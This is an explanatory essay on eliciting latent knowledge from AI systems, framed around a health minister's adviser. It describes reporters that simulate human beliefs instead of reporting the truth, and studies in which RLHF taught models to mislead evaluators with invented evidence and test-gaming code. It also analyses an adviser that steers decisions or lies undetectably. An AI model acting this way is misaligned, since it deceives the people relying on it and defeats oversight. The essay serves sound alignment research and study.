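Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

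This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever the person would be right. If a perfect fake is on the pedestal, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

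### Why better labels can't settle it

Developers train the reporter by comparing its answers with labels that people have given. Let e be the share of training cases that people label wrongly, and assume that the predictor always has the right answer and that the simulator predicts people perfectly. If the loss is the share of answers that differ from the labels, then

loss of the direct translator = e

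loss of the human simulator = 0.

The translator disagrees with every wrong label, while the simulator reproduces the labels, mistakes included. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong, all because the same kind of fake fooled them. Training will count 20 errors against the honest reporter and none against the other. (Mistakes with no pattern wouldn't help the simulator, since it couldn't predict them.)

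If people label every case correctly, e is zero and the two reporters tie. More careful labelling can therefore, at best, remove the simulator's advantage over the translator.

Christiano and colleagues worry more about the tie than about the mistakes, because they see several ways to limit the harm from mistakes. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, or train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. They could also look for ways to train a reporter on fewer examples. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable.

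If the two reporters tie, the outcome depends on which one is easier for the training process to find. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, but that dictionary may keep growing as the predictor becomes more advanced. A predictor that represents the world as atoms, or in terms nobody would recognise, could need a very long dictionary entry for a word like "diamond". The simulator needs a whole model of how people think, which stays the same size however advanced the predictor is. The simulator might therefore be the simpler of the two in the most advanced systems, where people most need the translator.

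### Two remedies and how they could fail

Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter, however unlikely that case is. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She might exploit a flaw in the camera's software. She knows what she did, so she can label the case as tampering even though the watchers see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the watchers then gets some cases wrong that the direct translator gets right.

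The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much better watcher, who checks for every flaw a person could think of. This reporter catches all of the operator's tricks, so it again scores as well as the translator. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. Giving people AI assistants would raise the standard further, but for some kinds of knowledge, training a large network may be more efficient than any method of inquiry people can follow.

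This remedy looks more useful to a health ministry than its counterexample suggests. Experts could write thousands of slanted briefings and label the slants, and developers could train the adviser to report them. Even if the adviser learned to report only the slants that a good expert could find, it would tell the minister about many that her own staff miss.

The other remedy comes from a competition the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to ideas that survived the counterexamples it had already published. The results also give new counterexamples to those ideas.

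Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. For example, a robber might make ten attempts to steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of it safe on the pedestal, raising the screen twice as fast each time. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames and a viewer sees nothing. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened, whereas the simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

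This fails if a small change in the predictor's state can stand for a large change in the world. Suppose the predictor describes the room in a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the list very little, but it can mean that the diamond is gone. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers a lot, so the penalty would count against it.

At the end of 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%.

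### What a careful minister would find convincing

Suppose the developers of the minister's adviser train it on people's ratings of its briefings. The briefing then has the same role as the camera, because it is all the raters see and the adviser controls what goes in it.

Careful raters can tell good answers from bad ones on vaccine uptake and screening. But an adviser that gives its best estimate and one that gives whatever a careful reader would find convincing will both earn high ratings, so we can't use the ratings to tell them apart.

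In the nurse visits example, suppose the adviser has absorbed enough scattered data to predict that the benefits fade by the time the children are ten, but the published trials stop at age five and show excellent results. An adviser that works like the direct translator will tell the minister that the benefits probably fade, while one that works like the human simulator will tell her that they last, because a careful minister would conclude that from the trials.

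Better raters would help only in part. If the developers replace hurried members of the public with epidemiologists, the adviser will learn to convince epidemiologists. It will have to be right about everything they can check, but on questions they can't check, such as adult health in thirty years, it will still give the answers they find most plausible.

The minister also can't solve the problem by asking the adviser whether its briefing is slanted. A simulator would give the answer she would give after reading the briefing carefully, so the better the briefing hid its slant, the more reassuring the answer would be. This could happen even if no one intended it and the adviser had no wish to deceive her.

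The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an adviser that writes persuasively about child health has not shown that it can predict anything. We have reason to think the predictor knows about the fake diamond because it predicts the video correctly. Before worrying about what the adviser conceals, the minister would want some sign that it knows more than it tells her, such as forecasts of children's health that keep coming true.

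### Honesty in a diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using causal influence diagrams, where circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can see, and an arrow into a reward shows what the reward depends on.

Let Y be the effect of the nurse visits on adult health. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from Y to the early trial results, and another runs from those results to the adviser's answer. Nobody who rates the answer can observe Y, so no arrow runs from Y to the adviser's reward, and this is why eliciting latent knowledge is difficult.

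Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty as Evans and colleagues do. To put honesty into a formula, they give the adviser its own model of the world, with its own probabilities P. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer z,

P(Y = y | what the adviser observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the adviser observes).

Friedl and colleagues define an honest adviser as one that gives the answer it considers most likely. This is precise, but the wording of a question can change which answer counts as honest. Suppose the adviser sees a 45% chance that the visits have no lasting effect, a 35% chance of a small benefit and a 20% chance of a large one. The honest answer is "none" if the minister asks how large the benefit is, but "yes" if she asks whether there is any, because the chance of some benefit is 55%. She would do better to ask for the probabilities. Friedl and colleagues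 mention that option, but their definition is for plain assertions, the kind of statement current language models mostly make.

Correct feedback is enough in some circumstances. If an evaluator can always see the truth and rewards true answers, an adviser gets the most reward on average by giving its best guess, which is also the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough adviser whose observations determine the answer will always guess correctly, so honest and truthful answers are the same. Their proof assumes that the answer doesn't affect the facts on which the reward depends. That assumption is reasonable for exam questions, but it fails if developers score advice by what happens after a ministry has acted on it.

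When the evaluator can't always see the truth, the adviser's reward depends on the evaluator's best guess, E. There are two cases:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the adviser can learn to predict, the best-rewarded answer is sometimes one that the adviser considers false. Any adviser that does as well as possible is then dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, "give the best guess about Y" and "match E" earn the same reward throughout training. A method that has no preference between equally successful advisers may produce either.

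Friedl and colleagues illustrate perfect feedback with a system that learns to judge computer programs from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system might have learned to predict either whether a program works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training with perfect feedback may produce a simulator, but not that it will, and it gives no probability. It also covers only methods that can't distinguish between advisers that behave equally well in training, so it doesn't apply to a method that examines the model's internals or somehow favours translators. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded informally that developers would need to use more than a model's behaviour. But the new result holds even though Friedl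 and colleagues assume that the adviser and its developers use the same concepts, which removes the difficulty that takes up most of the 2021 report.

### Does training reward convincing errors?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested part of this story with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, would approve of. Wen and colleagues trained two small models this way, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

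| Task | Training signal | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Imitation of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Imitation of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, but the share that were correct barely rose. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

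After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence sounded more plausible. One of its programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read, and its evaluator found the error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. Those models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the feedback, not this kind of training itself.

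The study used small models and gave evaluators only three minutes, whereas a minister with a week can check more. The programming signal was also crude, though it matched the evaluators' judgements almost as well as those judgements matched one another. Still, nobody told the models to mislead anyone, unlike in the experiments with hidden instructions. Auditors also have reason for caution, because a probe that caught a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly did little better than chance on these models.

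The study doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. A small model that argues for a false answer may be mistaken, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to elicit.

### Does the model know better?

To study that question, researchers need models that represent the right answer internally but output a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes to look for the right answer in the models' activations.

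The probes usually found it. Mallen and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the score were 90% without Bob and 50% with him, the probe would raise the 50% to about 86%. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the probe recovered 75% of the gap, which would raise the 50% to 80%.

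*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on other kinds of models and points out that the probes could do this after training only on prompts without Bob. ELK likewise requires a method that learns from cases where the model's answers are reliable and then recovers the truth in cases where they aren't.

But Mallen and colleagues had deliberately trained the models to give answers that differed from their latent knowledge. This extra training was narrow, and the models still needed the right answers for everyone except Bob. An adviser trained from the start to give convincing answers might have had little need for the honest ones, and its activations might not keep them in such a readable form. Researchers could also score these probes because they knew the correct answers, which no one has for the nurse visits.

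### Training a model to own up

Other researchers train the model itself to disclose what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model an alternate persona whose job is to reveal such knowledge, on the theory that a model can draw on its own internal states more directly than an outside decoder can. Developers still have to decide which of the persona's reports to reward. If they can judge only the easy ones, the translator and the simulator again score equally well.

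*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that answer some questions untruthfully because of censorship. Asking the same model to classify its own answer detected falsehoods well, which is encouraging for a minister who wants to ask follow-up questions. Extra training on examples that encourage confession and the disclosure of hidden information improved detection slightly for one Qwen model but not for a larger model. However, the researchers knew the truth about the censored topics, so the study can't show how a model would answer questions about a slant that nobody else could recognise.

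The experiment most relevant to the minister concerned political slant. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked whether a model could learn to be even-handed from articles that were all biased. They trained a small Llama model on articles with four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each prompt with the viewpoint of its article. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

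The original model scored 82.0% on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness. After training on the biased articles, it scored 64.8% with labels, 49.8% without labels, and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop. Claude models both wrote the articles and graded the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a guide only to the direction of the effect.

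Their other experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to one-digit sums. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers then described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs; the method worked in six and failed in three.

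The approach resembles a proposal in the 2022 competition to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model could learn how each evaluator in the series behaves and then respond badly to a description that no real evaluator would have produced. "UNBIASED" was such a description, and the model responded to it better than one might expect from the objection. But people can judge for themselves whether an article is even-handed or a one-digit sum is correct. The model may have drawn on what it had learned elsewhere about how unbiased people write, which would not help on questions where unbiased people are wrong.

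### One question in place of every other check

If one of these methods worked completely, the minister could put a single question to her adviser: "Is this advice slanted, and would I reject it if I knew what you know?" The argument that a truthful answer would make every other check unnecessary goes like this:

1. Slanted advice can change the minister's decision only if the adviser has information that she lacks, such as which studies it left out, which analyses it passed over, or how its wording tends to affect readers.
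2. A capable adviser can predict what she would decide if she had that information.
3. An adviser from which developers can elicit everything it knows will report that prediction truthfully when she asks.
4. So if it answers "no", the advice has not led her to a decision that the missing information would reverse, and if it answers "yes", she can ask what the information is.

Let d(A) be her decision after reading the advice, and d(K) the decision she would make if she knew everything the adviser knows. The second half of her question is whether d(A) and d(K) are the same. In the earlier nurse-visit example, a report that parents feel more confident was just enough to make her fund the visits. Suppose the adviser has also seen medical records that would change her mind. Then d(A) is to fund the visits and d(K) is not to, so a truthful adviser has to tell her that she would reject its advice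 if she knew everything it knows.

The argument is strong. Steering someone means influencing her in ways she doesn't notice or wouldn't accept, and her question is about exactly that. She doesn't need a complete list of possible slants, which nobody could write. Her question also covers unintended slant, as long as the adviser can tell that fuller information would change her mind. She can ask about a thirty-year forecast as easily as about next month's vaccine uptake, because she is asking what the adviser knows now and doesn't have to wait to see whether the forecast was right. She could even ask whether the adviser would have answered differently if it had expected her staff to check.

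If the argument is right, the person relying on the adviser would also no longer need an endless series of checkers to check one another. The adviser could tell her directly what an auditor, a critic or an opponent in a debate tries to discover from outside. Her trust would rest on the training method, which researchers could examine once for everyone, and she would not be at the adviser's mercy even if her staff forgot how to read a trial.

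All this requires more than Christiano and colleagues set out to achieve. They concentrate on a narrow version of ELK, which covers questions about the world with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. "Did you leave out a trial?" is that kind of question, but the answer to "Would I reject this if I knew what you know?" depends on how the minister would reason with knowledge she doesn't have, some of which she might not understand. Christiano and colleagues call a system that could warn people of influences they wouldn't approve of "a more ambitious version of ELK", and say the approaches in their report probably couldn't provide it.

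They propose a way to manage without it. Imagine that someone watches a skillfully chosen ten-second advertisement and five years later devotes her life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to her. But she could just as easily have watched many other advertisements, and after nearly all of them she would have thought the paperclips a bad idea. Her unusual outcome is a warning sign, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

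This is close to a counterfactual test on the reader instead of the adviser. The minister could ask a truthful model what she would decide after each of a hundred different briefings, all of which she would have found equally acceptable beforehand. If 97 of them would lead her to fund vaccination and the one she received leads her to fund screening, she should find out why. Her briefing might be slanted, or it might be one of the few that mention an important trial, and she can't tell which from the count alone. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their proposal, and they aren't sure that solving the narrow problem would let people ask a model such hypothetical questions.

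## What would remain unverified if the adviser were honest?

Suppose researchers succeed in making the minister's adviser truthfully report everything it believes. She asks whether its briefing is slanted, and whether she would reject it if she knew what the adviser knows. It sincerely answers no to both questions, but the briefing could still be slanted without the adviser knowing it.

### An adviser that doesn't know its own slant

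The predictor in Christiano and colleagues' vault needs information about the fake diamond to predict the video, but an adviser can be slanted without any information about its slant. People can speak with a strong regional accent without being able to describe it, and some sincerely believe they have none. Similarly, an adviser can quote relative risks in every briefing on screening without any internal record of the habit, so it could honestly but wrongly say that it isn't biased.

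An honest "no" should therefore reassure the minister only to the extent that the adviser would recognise its own slants.

But an honest adviser can test itself instead of relying on introspection. The minister can tell it to write 500 pairs of briefings that differ only in which party is in government, count its recommendations and report the result within her week. Although a dishonest adviser could fake the count, an honest one would report it accurately, even if it revealed a habit the adviser had never noticed.

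This works less well when the slant is in the adviser's beliefs. Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers have evaluated nurse visits in 40 places and found a benefit in 10. Journals published nine of the 10 favourable evaluations and nine of the 30 unfavourable ones. An adviser that learned from the journals has seen 18 evaluations, half of them favourable, so it believes the visits work in half of all places when the true share is a quarter. Changing the party in government won't reveal this mistake. If the minister asks whether she would reject the advice if she knew what the adviser knows, the true answer is no, because the adviser doesn't know about the unpublished evaluations either.

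The argument for asking a single question assumed that slanted advice can change her decision only if the adviser has information she lacks. Here neither of them has it.

A well-read adviser would know that journals prefer positive results and would adjust its estimate, but it can adjust only for distortions it knows about. Honesty doesn't prevent ordinary errors like this, but the minister also wanted neutral advice, and advice is slanted if its errors keep favouring the same programme.

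### Facts about the world and influence on the reader

Narrow ELK covers only plain facts about the outside world, which Christiano and colleagues contrast with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". A method could therefore solve narrow ELK and still give no reliable answer to "Are you trying to persuade me?"

This hardly matters in the vault example. If people learn from the reporter that the camera no longer shows the real room, they can reject the plan because they already know they want to keep the diamond. They don't need to understand how the tampering worked or anything else about the AI's mental state. The minister's priorities are less settled, and the advice may change them.

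Suppose the adviser could write either of two accurate and complete briefings for the person it advises. The first doesn't change her priorities, and she funds vaccination. The second dwells on quick results until she cares about little else, and she funds screening. The scores below are invented.

| Briefing | Result judged by her standards now | Result judged by her standards a year later |
|---|---|---|
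| Leads to vaccination | 7 | 7 |
| Leads to screening | 4 | 9 |

A briefing can change the standards by which a minister judges its result. A developer who asks ministers a year later how satisfied they are rewards the briefing whose result rates highest by the standards they hold after reading it, which is the one that changed their standards. A developer who shows ministers the predicted results in advance rewards the briefing whose result rates highest by their current standards. Narrow ELK can make those predictions truthful, but somebody still has to judge them before the briefing has influenced their standards.

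Even a procedure based on forecasts can end up relying on later judgements. If the minister doesn't understand the institutions and attitudes predicted for thirty years from now, she will be tempted to ask only whether people will be content, and people whose values someone has manipulated may be very content. She might also rely on a forecast of the ministry's own evaluation in ten years. If the adviser spends those years shaping the views of the officials who write it, she can learn little about the children from even an accurate forecast of a glowing evaluation.

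A reasonable reply is that the ministry can look ahead in short steps. This year's minister judges whether next year's ministry looks sensible, next year's minister does the same for the year after, and nobody has to evaluate a distant future. The ministry could also list in advance the influences it wants, such as published trials and visits to families, and bar the adviser from using any others. People already run their lives roughly this way, trusting tomorrow's self to plan the day after, so this approach may be no riskier than what happens without AI.

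Small changes can accumulate, though. If each year's minister tolerates a 3% rise in the weight her successor gives to quick results, after thirty years that weight will be about 2.4 times what it was (1.03³⁰). Values would drift without an AI too, and some of the change might be an improvement. The list of approved influences is also hard to write, because ministers ought to be open to criticism from other people, and those people will have AI advisers of their own.

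### Questions with no agreed answer

Even if the minister's priorities never changed, she would still have to decide how to weigh preventing a death at sixty against giving a child a healthier start in life. An honest adviser would tell her what it believes about this, but no later result would show whether that belief was right.

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future seems to depend on getting many hard philosophical questions right. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways this could happen:

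- People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and humanity reflects for thousands or millions of years.
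- AI systems stay corrigible, meaning that they let their users correct them. Enough users care about philosophy, and the AI systems keep those users safe until they have worked out the answers.

Dai thought something would probably go wrong on each route because of human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, and that if people have worked on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is some evidence the problem is hard. He also conceded a significant chance that people will get lucky and that a fairly good future won't require much philosophy.

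An honest adviser best fits the corrigible route, which AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about. He expected that overseers who care about philosophy would worry about their values drifting, and that a corrigible AI would take care not to corrupt those values. Dai replied that an AI unsure what its user wants has to ask, and that the question itself might corrupt the user. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions while it helped people develop a theory of which questions are risky.

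They disagreed most about whether AI could help with philosophy. Shah saw no reason why an overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together. Dai objected that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much, especially compared with how much it will speed up technology. He also expected developers to invest more in technical ability, because customers pay for it. Shah guessed that AI might narrow the gap between philosophy and technology, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and may have left more room for improvement there, but he called his intuitions on this fragile and probably wrong.

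In asking her single question, the minister also assumes that she would reach one particular decision if she knew everything the adviser knows. Suppose she would favour screening if she heard the case for older patients first, but nurse visits if she heard the case for children first, even though she would hear everything either way. The truthful answer would then be "it depends on the order in which I tell you". She would want to know this, but she still wouldn't know which order is neutral.

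### Could AI become good at philosophy?

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they fell short, he thinks they would probably come closer than humans do.

He mainly argues that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. Our ancestors evolved a general ability to reason, which also let them do philosophy, but evolution didn't select them for getting philosophy right. Developers could aim for good philosophy more directly.

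He describes two ways to do so. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This requires that people, and each generation of AI, can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In the second, proposed by Carl Shulman, developers would build several very capable systems with different rules of reasoning, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simple theories. They would see which system does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to questions nobody can verify.

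Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges weak points in his plan. Ideal Kantian and ideal utilitarian philosophers might reason equally well and never agree. Past some level, graders might be unable to recognise better work. Good rules for science might be poor rules for ethics, where reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that systems would grade their successors as well as the plan needs. They also discussed the danger that people would select against moral conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. For example, graders in a society that accepted slavery might well have marked down an abolitionist.

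Honesty would make Shulman's plan stronger. With an adviser that might be dishonest, a good record on checkable questions may show only that it behaves well where people can check. An honest adviser also gives its real opinion on questions people can't check, but there would still be serious doubt about whether its way of reasoning works for them. Agreement between several honest systems would reduce that doubt only a little if they had all learned their intuitions from the same books.

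In a 2026 conversation for Forethought, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether a good future requires philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions are enough. A ministry may not need philosophical agreement, since parliaments pass health budgets every year without agreeing on moral theory. But a vote can settle what the ministry will do without showing whether the advice behind it was neutral, and the voters may all have consulted the same adviser.

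An honest adviser can at least show the minister how much depends on the disputed question. Suppose screening would prevent 10 deaths, and nurse visits would add 300 years of healthy life. Screening comes out ahead only if she values preventing one death more than 30 years of healthy life. The adviser can truthfully report that threshold without knowing whether the right value is above or below it. She may find that her own value is far from 30, so she can choose without settling on an exact figure.

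### Who knows that the adviser is honest?

So far the minister has simply been lucky enough to have an honest adviser. Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

- The training method worked, and the adviser is honest.
- Researchers have good grounds for believing that it worked.
- The minister has good grounds for believing the researchers.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, and she can't verify the advice without the last.

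Researchers will find it hard to be sure that an adviser is honest, because a human simulator would pass every test they are able to mark. Christiano and colleagues hope for a method with no known counterexamples, but that is reassuring only if people are good at finding counterexamples. For systems that contain a second learning process inside the first, they suggest asking the model for a "certificate" along with its answer. The certificate could show, for example, that the answer came from the fastest procedure that also answers a wide range of other questions well, which would be some evidence for the answer. They call the approach plausible but say it has "huge questions and uncertainties".

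The minister could hardly evaluate such a certificate. Asking the adviser whether its honesty training worked wouldn't help either, because an honest adviser and a human simulator would both say yes. Nguyen gave particle physics as an example of a field that outsiders can trust, because anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Research on honest AI has no equally visible success.

Researchers could stage a demonstration that she would understand. They could train an adviser using raters who have seen only the trials that stop at age five, and give it enough other data to predict that the benefits fade. They could then check whether it says so or tells the raters what they already believe. Success in many such cases would be good evidence, but it would still mean extrapolating to questions where the researchers don't know the answer either.

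The best reply to all this is that she would take much less on trust than she does now, since she would have to accept one claim about a training method rather than a new claim with every briefing. People board aircraft on similar grounds. The comparison is imperfect because slanted briefings, unlike crashes, usually aren't public, but a widely examined method would deserve more trust than an adviser's own assurance.

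She would still have to allow for a failure at any step. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the method works, a 90% chance that her supplier applied it properly, and a 95% chance that nobody has since changed the system in a way that undoes it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that all three did is about 68%.

### An overseer who knows what the adviser knows

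Before the report on ELK, Paul Christiano had described a more demanding goal, which he called universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to an AI system if the overseer knows everything the system knows. Since it is unclear what an AI system believes, this has to hold for any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. Learning what the system believes would give the overseer no reason to change an answer, because the overseer would already have taken those beliefs into account. The overseer could be a large team with AI assistants.

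Universality would help most with manipulation. Suppose the adviser opens its briefing with the story of one family because it predicts that the story will move the minister. A universal overseer would know this reason and could tell her. Someone would still have to decide whether a moving story is an acceptable influence.

It would also expose some slants that the adviser can't report. One part of a system may track which phrases readers find convincing, while the part that answers questions has no access to that information. The overseer would have access to the information in both parts. But if unpublished evaluations show that nurse visits seldom work, and neither the adviser nor the overseer has seen them, the overseer will share the adviser's mistake.

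Even if an overseer knows everything the adviser knows, that knowledge won't settle a moral question the adviser can't settle. It also won't help the minister unless she has reason to trust the overseer. She can't avoid this problem by learning everything the adviser knows, because then she would hardly need its advice.

### Is solving ELK necessary, sufficient or neither?

Here "solving ELK" means finding a method that makes this adviser report what it knows, even if the method would fail in the worst case. Whether such a method is necessary or sufficient for verifying advice depends on the kind of advice.

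| Kind of advice | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims her staff can check in time, such as the screening figures | No | For honesty, yes, but the adviser can still be mistaken |
| Facts the adviser knows and nobody can check in time, such as whether the benefits of nurse visits fade | Yes | For honesty, yes, if she has reason to believe the method worked |
| Selection, order and wording | No, because counterfactual tests can find many slants | No, because the adviser may not know its own slant |
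| Advice that may change her priorities | Only if nobody else can predict the change | No, because someone must judge the change in advance |
| Contested moral questions | Only to confirm that the adviser means what it says | No, because a sincere opinion can be wrong |

Solving ELK, then, is neither necessary nor sufficient for verifying advice in general. It comes closest to being both for facts that only the adviser knows. It is necessary for those facts almost by definition, because any method that gave the minister good grounds to trust the adviser's report of such a fact, without waiting for the outcome, would itself solve ELK for that adviser. If a second adviser independently made the same forecast, she would have some evidence that the forecast is true, but not that either adviser had told her everything it knew.

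Honest reports of facts can sometimes make it unnecessary to answer a moral question. If the adviser honestly says that the benefits of the visits will probably be gone by the time the children are ten, the minister has much less to weigh against a death at sixty, and she may be able to choose without deciding how much a healthier adult life is worth.

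## How far should one rely on advice that cannot be fully checked?

The minister has to fund something at the end of the week, whether or not she has verified the briefing. If she ignores the adviser, she has to rely on a small staff who haven't had time to read all the trials, and their mistakes can also deprive people of years of healthy life. So she needs a way to decide when unverified advice is good enough to act on.

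### Weighing the gain against the loss

A simple rule is to rely on advice when the expected gain from better judgement is greater than the probability of steering times the loss it would cause. Let p be the probability that the adviser is steering her on this decision, whether or not anyone intends it. Let G be what she gains over deciding alone if it isn't steering her, and L what she loses if it is. She should rely on the advice if

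(1 − p)G > pL,

which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

Suppose she puts p at 10% and has two decisions to make with the same adviser. The first is where to send mobile vaccination clinics this month. Uptake figures arrive within weeks, and she can move the clinics if they are in the wrong place. The second is whether to sell the buildings the visiting nurses work from and spend the money on screening. If she sells, the nurses would find other jobs, and rebuilding the service would take many years. The figures below are invented and count years of healthy life.

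| Decision | G | L | Expected gain | Expected loss | Rely if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send the clinics | 20 | 30 | 18 | 3 | 40% |
| Whether to sell the buildings | 100 | 1,500 | 90 | 150 | 6.25% |

She should take the advice on the clinics but not on the buildings, even though she trusts the adviser equally on both. If a clean audit lowered p to 4.5%, she could justifiably rely on the advice about the buildings, but not if it lowered p only to 8%. And 10% may be too low for the larger decision, since a strategic adviser would steer only when the stakes were high.

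If she sold only one building in ten to reduce the risk, the threshold would still be 6.25%, because both the gain and the loss would be divided by ten. A trial sale helps only if it would expose bad advice before she sells the rest, and a one-year trial can't show how the nurses affect adult health thirty years later.

Some choices that look reversible have the same problem. The ministry could cut the nurses' budget this year and restore it next year, but it will do so only if someone discovers that the cut was a mistake. Under this rule, a choice is reversible if she can undo it easily and would find out in time that she should.

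The rule also depends on her estimates of G, L and p, which she shouldn't get from the adviser. An adviser that favoured selling the buildings might describe the sale as easy to reverse. Her staff can estimate, without any medical knowledge, how long it would take to rehire the nurses.

### Trusting an adviser on some questions only

The minister would need much stronger grounds to follow the adviser on every question. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, discuss when someone should hand over decisions to an AI. Even if the AI shares her values, she should hand over every possible decision only if she has what they call total trust in it. For any quantity X and any threshold t, this means that

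E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

For example, if she learns that the AI expects the visits to add at least 300 healthy years, she must expect at least 300 herself. The same must hold for everything else the AI could have a view on. If its values may differ from hers, the difference must be very small.

A narrower arrangement can tolerate much more disagreement. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about investments. An adviser doesn't even have to be well calibrated. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a forecaster says 60% only when it is going to rain and 40% only when it isn't. Someone who would otherwise put the chance at 50%, and who faces only bets on rain, never loses by letting the forecaster choose. (She would do better still by learning what the forecasts mean and placing the bets herself, which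 is a reason to prefer advice to delegation.)

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a capable AI changes which decisions people face. An adviser that can read every file in the ministry may find options the minister's staff would have missed, and some may be riskier than anything she faces now. Its advice about those options has to be good enough to make up for the danger of having them.

Someone who can't estimate how likely an AI adviser is to steer her can still limit the damage. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses an official who asks an AI which patients should get a risky treatment. The treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating a patient who would benefit scores 1 and treating one who wouldn't scores −1, so an official who can't tell patients apart does best by treating nobody, which scores 0.

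The official then lets the AI use an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the official treats them, scoring an average of 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI lies about the same split, reporting that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall figure and the official can't detect the lie. The official treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and scores an average of −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, the rule above would favour using the AI if the chance of the worse one was below 40%.

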